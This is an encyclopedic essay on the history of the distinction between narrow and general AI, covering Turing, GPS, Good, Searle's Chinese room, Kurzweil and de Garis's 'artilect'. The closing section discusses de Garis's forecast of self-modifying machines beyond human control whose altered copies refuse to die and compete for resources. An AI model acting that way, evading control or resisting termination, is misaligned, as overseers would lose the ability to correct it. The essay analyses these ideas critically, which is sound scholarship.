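# Strong AI, artilects and general intelligence: the history and use of the distinction from narrow AI

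## General intelligence as the first aim of AI, and the turn to specialised programs, 1950–1980

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish narrow AI, which handles only one task or domain, from general systems, which would be able to learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Writers have called such a general system human-level AI, strong AI, an artilect and, since the late 1990s, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The field's founders took general ability as their goal in the 1950s, and a separate word for it became useful only once most working programs did just one thing.

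A chess program can return a strong move for a given position, but it can't answer a letter because it has no way of taking one in. An office worker could ask a second, hypothetical program in ordinary English to answer the letter, find the mistake in a budget, book a train or learn a new client's filing system, and it would make a fair attempt at each.

Three separate questions arise about these programs:

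- How many tasks can the machine do, or learn to do? This is its generality, and the office program has far more of it.
- How well does it do each task? Here the chess program may be ahead. It might beat every human player alive, while a manager has to correct the letters that the office program writes.
- Does it have a mind? Nothing in the description of either program settles whether it understands the letter or the chess position, or experiences anything at all.

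Skill does not require breadth. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person but can do almost nothing else. Many later terms nevertheless mix questions about skill, breadth and minds. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for a claim about minds, but other writers later used the phrase for breadth and skill.

### General ability as the starting point

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing made breadth central to the study of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced the question whether machines can think, which he found too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum with two five-digit numbers and a chess problem. He liked the question-and-answer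 form because it lets the interrogator bring in almost any field of human activity, so a machine with only one skill would fail when the interrogator changed the subject.

The game also tests skill, but the machine has to match a person, so doing long sums instantly would reveal that it was a machine. On whether such a machine would have a mind, Turing replied only that nobody has direct access to anyone else's experience either, and that people politely assume others think. He ended the paper by suggesting that researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or could give a machine good sense organs and teach it English much as one teaches a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

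Five years later, the American researchers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money for ten men to work on the whole problem for two months in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. These are general faculties rather than specific tasks, so a machine able to form concepts could presumably form them about chess, chemistry or bookkeeping. The researchers expected a significant advance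 on at least one of these aims by the end of the summer.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the most direct attempt to program general ability, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) dates from about 1957, and Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. They based many of its mechanisms on how human volunteers solved problems. Newell and Simon (1975) recalled in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that they had asked people to think aloud while solving problems and had analysed the transcripts.

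The main method in GPS is means-ends analysis. The program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looks up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the conditions for the action already hold, the program applies it. If not, it makes those conditions a new goal and repeats the procedure for that goal.

A small puzzle illustrates the procedure. A monkey stands at the door of a room. Bananas hang out of reach from the ceiling in the centre, and a box is by the window. The monkey can *walk*, *push* the box, *climb* onto it, or *grab* the bananas.

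1. The goal is a monkey with bananas in its hand, and at present the hand is empty. The action for that difference is *grab*. It requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box, so the program sets up those conditions as a new goal.
2. The box is at the window and should be in the centre. The action for that difference is *push*, which requires the monkey to be on the floor beside the box. The monkey is at the door, so this too becomes a new goal.
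3. The monkey should be at the window. The action is *walk*, which requires only that the monkey be on the floor. The program applies it.
4. The conditions for *push* now hold. The program applies it, and monkey and box are both in the centre.
5. One condition for *grab* is still missing, because the monkey is on the floor. The action for a difference in height is *climb*, and the program applies it.
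6. The program applies *grab*, and the puzzle is solved.

The answer is to walk, push, climb and then grab. The program found it by starting from the last action, and never tried pushing the box into the other corners. A program that tried actions at random might have spent a long time on that.

But a person had to write down a great deal before the program could start. They had to decide that a situation consists of the monkey's place, the box's place, the monkey's height and the contents of its hand. They had to list the four actions with their conditions and effects, list the possible differences, and draw up the table that pairs each difference with an action. They also had to rank the differences. If the program had dealt with the monkey's height before the position of the box, it would have sent the monkey up onto the box at the window, and the attempt would have ended there because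 none of the four actions gets the monkey down.

The differences, actions and table written for the monkey problem don't help with other problems. Newell and Simon used the same method on the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the goal is an expression of the form X = some number. For 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, the method removes the unwanted 2X on the right by subtracting 2X from both sides, which leaves 3X + 3 = 15. It then removes the unwanted 3 on the left by subtracting 3 from both sides, which leaves 3X = 12. Finally, it removes the unwanted coefficient by dividing both sides by 3, which gives X = 4. The loop of comparing and reducing is the same one that got the monkey its bananas, but the differences, actions and table are all new, and a person who already understood algebra wrote them.

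GPS was general in its method but depended on its programmers for everything else. How to write tasks in a form that one program could work on became a research problem in itself, which Ernst and Newell (1967) addressed in a conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. John McCarthy, the first-named proposer of the Dartmouth project, thought GPS had a more basic problem than the labour of writing tables. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) judged it unsuccessful as a general problem solver because problems do not in general consist of turning one expression into another by fixed rules, and because most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals does not fit into such rules. He credited GPS with one lasting idea, as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain.

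### Two statements of the general aim

While GPS was running into these limits, some writers described far more capable machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the best-known description in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

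Good wrote that this last claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Readers often miss this condition because quotations tend to stop before it, as the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* does. Good still favoured building such a machine, and opened his paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early.

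Good's definition includes both breadth and skill, since the machine must surpass the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. His argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, a case he did not separate from the broader one. Such a machine would start the same sequence even if it were poor at poetry and law, provided that designing machines does not itself require most other human abilities.

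His approach also differed from Newell and Simon's. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. Newell and Simon thought they had already identified the right kind of machine. In their 1975 lecture, published in 1976, they called it a physical symbol system and claimed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

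A symbol, in Newell and Simon's sense, is a physical pattern, and symbols combine into larger structures called expressions. The system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Any ordinary computer running a suitable programming language fits this description. Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including human beings, would turn out on analysis to be such a system.

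They defined general intelligent action as having "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". This meant that in any real situation, the system's behaviour should suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The definition takes the breadth of human intelligence as its standard. It concerns behaviour and leaves open whether the system has experiences.

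Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that might be false. They described the field's usual procedure as picking a task that calls for intelligence and writing a program to do it. Researchers had by then written scores of such programs, perhaps hundreds, for puzzles, games, scheduling, language and vision. This growing list supported the idea that symbol systems can do each task, but it was much weaker support for the idea that one symbol system could do them all. Newell and Simon recognised this weakness, and pointed to GPS and its descendants and to components that many programs shared. They also drew support from psychology, where programs of this kind imitated human problem solving step by step, and from the lack of an equally precise rival theory.

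Neural networks later emerged as a rival to symbolic programs. They store what they learn in large tables of numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other program at classifying photographs by a wide margin, and networks have since overtaken symbolic programs in many domains. Their success counts against the hypothesis that symbols are necessary for intelligence, unless "symbol" is stretched to cover any number in a computer's memory, which would leave the hypothesis with little content.

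### Why specialised programs won the 1970s

General methods were repeatedly held back by the growth of search. If a program considers B possible steps at each point and looks D steps ahead, it has to examine about B^D sequences. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means examining about 900 positions. Looking four moves ahead means about 810,000, and six means about 729 million. Programmers found ways to reduce the search. One technique, called alpha-beta, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In good conditions, it needs to examine only a thousand positions to get the same answer that would otherwise take a million. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly.

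Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while chess programs of the time explored a million or more. Research suggested that chess masters recognise familiar patterns on the board and associate each with a plausible move. Master-level play might require about 50,000 stored patterns. The program in the algebra example does not search, because it contains enough knowledge to choose the right step each time.

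Researchers called means-ends analysis and similar techniques "weak methods", meaning methods to fall back on when a program lacks the knowledge to avoid search. This use of "weak" is unrelated to Searle's later contrast between strong and weak AI. The general part of a problem solver was thus weak, and its strength came from knowledge of the particular domain. For anyone who wanted good results within a few years, the obvious course was to choose one domain and fill the program with knowledge about it.

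By 1975, Newell and Simon counted few programs that worked at a professional level. The best known were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for chemists. Chess programs and some theorem provers had reached the level of a competent amateur. Programs that had to see, hear speech or move a robot through a real room were far below human performance.

Sir James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, criticised AI research in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain. He divided the field into the automation of particular jobs, the use of computers to study the brain, and a middle category, centred on robots, meant to connect the two. He saw value in the automation and the brain research, as long as each stayed close to its own subject matter. Hopes for general ability lay in the middle category, and he thought its results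 had fallen far short of its promises. A main reason he gave was that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively as problems became larger. John McCarthy and others opposed him that year in a televised debate on the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. British funding for AI shrank after the report.

Newell and Simon instead attributed slow progress to how few people and how little money had gone into the work. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither gave a funding body much reason to prefer general systems over specialised ones.

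Specialised systems, meanwhile, had begun to produce results that mattered to experts outside computer science. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, led the work on DENDRAL at Stanford. A mass spectrometer breaks a chemical compound into fragments and measures their masses, and DENDRAL used those measurements to work out which molecular structures could have produced them. The number of possible structures grows rapidly with the number of atoms, so DENDRAL used rules supplied by chemists to exclude most candidates early on.

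MYCIN, also from Stanford, held several hundred rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was causing a patient's infection. A rule might state, roughly, that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacterium probably entered through the gut, then there is some evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. Programs built from rules that specialists supply became known as expert systems.

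Expert systems kept part of the older ambition. MYCIN's rules were separate from the machinery that applied them, so a programmer could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject and reuse the machinery. McCarthy traced the commercial "shells" of the 1980s, which were rule-applying programs sold without rules, to work by Newell and Simon in the 1950s. A shell is general in the way GPS was, and a person has to supply the knowledge for each new field.

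In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) wrote that the field advances largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with gradual refinements. He suggested that its history could be written as a map of the tasks that programs had come to perform. He considered the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing knowledge and recognising things, to be almost independent of those tasks. A researcher could therefore add many tasks to the map without getting much closer to a machine that combines all of these functions.

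### McCarthy's complaint

McCarthy had chosen generality as the subject of his own Turing Award lecture in 1971. He never published it, because he could not write up his thoughts to his satisfaction. He tried again in 1986, and the Association for Computing Machinery printed *Generality in artificial intelligence* in its monthly journal in December 1987. He found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever".

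He named two symptoms. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, and nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. Such a store would cover what happens when a robot moves an object, how buying and selling work, and what a person can be expected to know about his own family, among other things.

He used MYCIN as an example. It had many rules about bacteria but could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, because it could not represent processes in time. Systems of its type could apply a rule only to particular named things. If told that heat kills bacteria and that a sealed container with no living bacteria inside counts as sterile, a person can conclude that heating a sealed can will sterilise it, but such a system cannot, because it would have to go through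 the bacteria one at a time and nobody has a list of them.

McCarthy thought that generality alone was not hard to achieve. In the 1950s R. M. Friedberg represented behaviour in a completely general way, as an arbitrary computer program, and tried to make a machine learn by changing the program at random and testing the result. The machine learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. A small change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the text of a program, so random edits almost never improve it.

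His own proposal, held since 1958, was to state facts in formal logic, independently of how a program might use them. The fact that two colliding objects make a noise can help someone make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or conclude from silence that two cars missed each other, whereas a rule written for one purpose supports only one of these uses.

McCarthy acknowledged problems with the proposal. The theorem provers of 1969 could not control their search and were too slow to use in this way. There was also the frame problem, which is that a program that reasons about actions needs to be told what each action leaves unchanged, for example that painting a block does not move it. With 100 actions and 100 features of the world, this can require nearly 10,000 statements. Exceptions to general rules were another difficulty, because the list of them can always be extended. Birds can fly,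 for example, but penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete cannot.

In the late 1970s, logicians developed ways to state that a bird flies unless something is abnormal, and to assume that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply it. McCarthy thought this helped a good deal with exceptions and with the frame problem. He still called a general store of common-sense knowledge elusive, because whenever he and his colleagues settled on a set of statements, they could think of situations in which the statements failed.

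### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

Progress on separate tasks changed how people used the word "intelligence". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as evidence of intelligence. This pattern is called the AI effect, and a popular version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever machines have not done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech both began as AI problems, but many people now regard them as ordinary engineering.

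Chess is the standard case. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In their 1975 lecture, they said brute-force search looked much less promising for playing good chess than it once had. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using a great deal of brute-force search. Critics replied that it had calculated without understanding anything.

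It was reasonable for critics to stop using chess as a test of general ability, though some of them were surely changing the standard once a machine had met it. People had admired chess as a sign of intelligence because a human who plays it well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue played better than any human and could do none of those other things, so its victory showed that chess skill is poor evidence of general ability in a machine. This defence does not cover every case, since a critic who always asks for the next unsolved task can go on denying intelligence to a machine no matter how many tasks it has learned.

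## Searle's "strong AI" of 1980 and how the phrase changed its meaning

Critics who complained that Deep Blue calculated without understanding were asking whether it had a mind. The American philosopher John Searle had published the best-known argument behind that complaint in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), seventeen years before the match. The paper also introduced the phrase "strong AI", which later changed its meaning. Readers who miss the change can take Searle's argument to rule out far more than it does.

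### Searle's two views of AI

Searle contrasted two views of programs that imitate human thinking. On the view he called weak or cautious AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist with a theory of how people memorise lists, for example, can write the theory as a program and check whether it makes the same mistakes people do. On the view he called strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI in this paper.

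His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale University that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story leaves this out, but people answer no. The program could answer such questions too, because it held a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI make two claims about a program like this:

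- The machine literally understands the story and answers the questions.
- What the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand stories and answer questions about them.

Searle added in a note that Schank himself was not necessarily committed to these claims. He thought Newell and Simon were more clearly committed to them, because they had written in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. Their later physical symbol system hypothesis concerns only intelligent action, so someone could accept it and still reject Searle's strong AI.

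### The Chinese room

Searle tested the two claims by imagining that he ran such a program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first, and finally a third batch with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. For example, a rule might tell him to pass back a particular symbol if one squiggle comes before another in the third batch and a certain shape occurs in the second.

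The people outside call the first batch a script, which is Schank's word for the background information about restaurants. They call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. He knows none of this. Searle also supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He can then correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the man ate the hamburger without knowing that the question mentions a hamburger.

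The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Readers outside find the two sets of answers equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle's argument against the first claim was that he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding, and that a computer running it has nothing he lacks that would let it understand.

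Searle's conclusion about the second claim is weaker. If a program can run with no understanding anywhere, it can't be the whole explanation of understanding, but it might still be part of one. He admitted that he had not ruled this out, and said only that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

Searle later set the argument out as a short proof, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the 1990 wording. The first premise is that programs are formal, or syntactic, in that they work on symbols by shape. The second is that minds have contents, or semantics, in that thoughts are about something. The third is that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Searle concludes that programs are not sufficient for minds. Critics have mostly attacked the third premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

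### The systems reply

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers before he published it, and he labelled each reply with the place where he had heard it. Researchers at Berkeley gave the systems reply. They granted that the man does not understand Chinese, but argued that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand.

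Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Since everything in the system would be in him, Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

The last step is the doubtful one. A person's visual system works out distances by comparing the images from the two eyes, though the person may know no geometry. So a process inside someone can do things that he can't do himself, and Searle needs a further reason to say that understanding could never be one of them. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, suggested that the Chinese speaker might be a virtual mind, which exists in the running program the way a folder exists on a computer screen. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that one system could run a Chinese program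 and a Korean program at the same time. There might then be two virtual minds, neither identical to the system that runs both.

Searle also rejected the idea that the man's head contains a second mind that understands Chinese. The part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part has only rules about which symbol follows which. He also thought the reply would imply that stomachs understand things, since at some level of description a stomach takes in information, processes it and produces an output. A defender can answer that no stomach replies sensibly to questions about a story, but this defence relies on sensible answers being enough to establish understanding, which is what the two sides dispute.

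The systems reply weakens Searle's argument as a proof, because something else in the room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, but it gives no evidence that anything does.

### The robot reply

The robot reply, from Yale, starts from the fact that the man's symbols have no connection with the things they stand for. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, the robot could see hamburgers, pick them up and hammer nails. On this view, its word for a hamburger would then have the right sort of link with hamburgers, and the robot would understand the word.

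Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in its legs, but nobody has told him this. He still matches shapes by rule, and he understands no more than before.

Some philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning from causal connections between its use and things in the world. On such a theory, it doesn't matter that the man is unaware of the camera, as long as the connection exists. Jerry Fodor defended a version of the robot reply along these lines the same year.

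Searle's second answer to the robot reply is harder to rebut. Adding cameras, limbs and contact with the world amounts to conceding that handling symbols is not enough. Even if the robot does understand, it does so because of both its program and its connections to the world, whereas strong AI in Searle's sense is the claim that the program alone is enough. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a machine could have a mind may not care much about losing on that point.

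### The brain simulator reply

Researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a different program, which simulates the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story and answering the questions. It stores no facts about restaurants. They argued that anyone who denies that this machine understands the story must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

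Searle found this an odd proposal from a supporter of strong AI, because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that people could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the man's papers with a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a connection between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has turned the right ones, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes do together. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firings but leaves out whatever it is about real nerve cells that produces understanding.

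He could not say what that is. He compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, biological processes that depend on particular chemistry, and pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. He said that whether some other chemistry could also produce a mind was a question for experiment. But without an account of what nerve cells have and pipes lack, his claim that the pipes understand nothing rests on how absurd the alternative sounds, and the idea that a brain understands sounds almost as absurd when the brain is described one cell at a time.

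In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a related objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they said that a brain has a vast number of simple units working in parallel, so nobody should expect one unit to understand the conversation. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese, each following a small set of instructions. He thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the crowd understood anything.

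Searle's argument and the systems reply apply equally to neural networks and to Schank's program. Most of the numbers in a neural network are not symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, but a computer still runs the network by fixed arithmetic, which a person with enough time and paper could in principle do by hand.

### Storms, sums and other machines

Searle thought his opponents had confused simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason why a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Russell and Norvig (2003), in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, replied that some simulations are the real thing. A computer simulation of addition is addition, and a simulated chess game is a chess game. They thought that whether mental processes are more like storms or more like sums depends on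 one's theory of mental states, so the rainstorm example can't show which theory is right.

Searle held that machines can think, because human beings are machines and they think. He also expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one would think, and he left open whether quite different materials could also produce thought. He objected to the idea that a machine could have a mind solely because it ran the right program. People sometimes misremember this as a claim that no machine can think.

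Searle also conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it, as long as nobody knew how it worked. He thought people would stop doing so once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. His opponents see no reason why learning this should matter so much, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate as a whole inconclusive.

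### Why Searle's claim has nothing to do with breadth

Searle chose to discuss a very narrow program, Schank's, which dealt with stories about restaurants. He said that the details did not matter, and that the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life. It would therefore apply to a program that could also discuss tax law and the works of Dickens. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, however, Schank's program could have understood its restaurant stories while knowing about nothing else.

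The argument also sets no limit on skill. Searle stipulated that the answers from the room were as good as a native speaker's, because he wanted to show that even perfect answers don't prove understanding. Having a mind and being general are therefore independent properties, as these four possible machines show.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Has no mind | A chess program that beats every human player and experiences nothing | A program that can learn any office job and talk about any subject, without understanding a word |
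| Has a mind | An artificial copy of a bee's nervous system, if bees have minds, which can find flowers and do little else | An artificial brain made of working nerve cells sufficiently like human ones |

If Searle was right, a program alone can never put a machine in the lower row. His argument does not rule out a machine in the upper right cell, which could write reports, design circuits, put people out of work or break into a bank's computers. Someone who finds the Chinese room completely convincing can consistently expect such a machine within the year.

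### From a claim about minds to a level of ability

Searle used his phrase a little loosely. He defined strong AI as a claim, but in the abstract of his paper he used it for the attempt to create mental states artificially, and later he wrote of "the strong AI project". A project, unlike a claim, has a product, so it was easy to start calling the product strong AI too. The ordinary meaning of "strong" probably helped, since it suggests a powerful machine much more readily than a bold thesis in the philosophy of mind.

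The meaning of "weak AI" also changed. Russell and Norvig defined the weak AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines that do so are actually thinking. Their strong hypothesis is close to Searle's first claim but omits his claim about explaining human psychology. Their weak hypothesis is new. Searle's weak AI was about using computers to study the mind, and a person could believe in that while doubting that any machine would ever act intelligently.

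Russell and Norvig reported that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. They agreed with this attitude, and compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether they can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this makes no difference to naval engineers. The comparison is fair for someone who builds programs, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a machine can suffer, because that question is not about English usage.

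In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined strong AI as "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence", a meaning unrelated to either hypothesis. He contrasted it with narrow AI, which performs a specific useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so at least as well as a person. He distinguished the two only by breadth and skill, which Searle's definition had left out.

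A cartoon that Kurzweil reproduced in the book shows how he pictured the change from narrow to strong AI. A man representing the human race writes signs that name things only people can do. Signs for playing master-level chess and recognising faces already lie on the floor, because machines can do those things. Signs for having common sense, reviewing a film, translating speech and cleaning a house are still on the wall. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as programmers combined methods and learned more about the brain. He thought the era of strong AI would begin once the signs for tasks that require a human grasp of language had come down.

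Kurzweil dated this to about 2029. He tied it to Turing's game, and in 2002 he had agreed the rules of a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. A machine that passed would only match an average educated person, which is less than his definition of strong AI requires. But he argued that a machine at human level would soon go beyond it, because machines can copy what they learn to one another, remember exactly, and combine the best human skill in every field. He still did not expect an immediate explosion of intelligence. He wrote that a hundred people picked from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence, and he put the vast expansion in the mid-2040s. His use of "strong AI" therefore covers machines ranging from the level of an average adult to far beyond any human.

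Kurzweil discussed the Chinese room in a later chapter on whether computers can be conscious, but he used Searle's term "strong AI" for something other than that question. Others foresaw the conflict between the two meanings. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, decided against "strong AI" as a book title partly because Searle had already used it. Hugo de Garis, who coined "artilect", set aside the question of machine minds.

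### Two meanings in use at once

Both senses are still current. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses strong AI for the view that a machine's seemingly intelligent actions can be real intelligence. General reference works list AGI, superintelligence and a conscious machine as competing meanings, and often treat weak AI as another name for narrow AI. Antonio Lieto, who studies computer models of thought, objected in 2021 to treating weak and narrow AI as the same. He argued that researchers who build such models can learn about the mind without supposing that the models have minds, which is weak AI in very nearly Searle's original sense, whether or not a given model is narrow.

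Under Russell and Norvig's definitions, a machine with general intelligence but no mind would confirm the weak AI hypothesis and be a counterexample to the strong one. Yet if it were also more capable than people, it would be strong AI by Kurzweil's definition.

*The strong and the weak*, an undated article in the trade magazine Technology Decisions, shows how Searle's question can be confused with the question of whether AI is dangerous. It refers to the *Terminator* films, in which machines make war on humanity, and then reports that many academics doubt whether "true AI" is possible. As the article describes it, their doubt is about whether a machine can have a mind or can only act as though it had one. That doubt offers no reassurance about the films, because a machine without a mind would be just as dangerous if it acted the same way.

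The Chinese room is not a reason to reject Kurzweil's forecast of strong AI by about 2029, or his warning that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, though there may be other good reasons to reject both. A reader could make the same mistake here by concluding that the forecast must fail because Searle refuted strong AI, and would then dismiss the warning too.

The opposite mistake is to infer a mind from capability. Kurzweil's book quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted machines able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject, and said the presence of minds in them would then be "self-evident". Such machines would be strong AI in the capability sense, but their ability to discuss any subject would not settle the disagreement between Searle and his critics over whether they had minds. Searle had already granted that the room's answers were perfect.

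## De Garis's artilect: the definition, the arithmetic and the predicted war, 1989–2008

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had moved from theoretical physics into AI, asked what would follow if the field succeeded, rather than joining the dispute between Searle and his critics. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) forecast that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. The central question of world politics would then be whether humans or machines were to be the dominant species. He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and explained the word with Good's term "ultraintelligent machine". He also asked for a world conference on the subject.

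The article was very different from other pieces in the same issue of AI Magazine (*Vol. 10 No. 2*, 1989), which included an article on how far expert systems could go and a report on a prize for the chess program Deep Thought.

De Garis had written a second paper in May 1989, and a philosophy journal published it the following year. In the published version, he names Searle among the philosophers who thought AI researchers claimed too much. He says he will not discuss how mind relates to brain or whether AI is possible; he assumes it is and asks about the moral consequences.

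### Beyond control by definition

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) called it naive to expect, as many people did, that engineers could make very intelligent machines obedient. He accepted that engineers would build machines that showed real intelligence and still obeyed completely, but he wrote that "such machines are not artilects according to my conception of the word". He reserved the word for a machine clever enough to modify itself and search out new structures and behaviours. A few paragraphs later he wrote that an artilect "by definition, is beyond our control".

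De Garis defines artilects as beyond human control, so the claim that we can't control them is true by definition. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that designs better medicines and computers than any human team, and that always waits for a person to approve its next step. It isn't an artilect in de Garis's sense, however clever it is. A government deciding whether to fund the laboratory would want to know whether a machine can be that capable and still obey, which can't be settled by definition. Good had treated this as an open question when he made the machine's docility a condition of his forecast.

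The definition could still be useful, because it picks out the machines that a worried government might want to forbid and leaves the medicine designer legal. But de Garis did not keep to it. In the same paper he also used "artilect" for any artificial intelligence, and wrote that an artilect is by definition highly intelligent. In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published under that title in 2005, de Garis (2001) made the word shorthand for a "godlike massively intelligent machine" and left control out. In the draft's glossary he even mentioned early artilects that would clean people's houses. Better household robots would be evidence that artilects in this later sense were on their way, but not that artilects in the 1990 sense were, because a robot that cleans the house when its owner asks is under control.

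### From self-modification to danger

De Garis gave reasons for expecting machines to escape control. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and an artilect could add components to itself without any obvious limit, while genes fix the plan of a human brain. He imagined an artilect running "Darwinian experiments" on parts of itself and keeping the changes that worked. Each improvement would make the next one quicker, until people seemed like mice to the artilect.

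De Garis saw a difficulty in the phrase "the changes that worked". A machine can judge a change to one of its parts by whether the part now serves the machine's goals better. But at the top of its design there must be some structures that no higher structure judges, and if the machine alters those, it has no obvious standard for judging the change. Living things face the same problem, and evolution settles it by survival. De Garis thought it "just possible" that an artilect would have no alternative to survival as the test.

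Using survival as a standard also creates problems. If an artilect experimented by making altered copies of itself, a copy it judged a failure might refuse to die. Such copies would then accumulate and use scarce resources. De Garis saw three options: the artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or leave for space in search of more resources.

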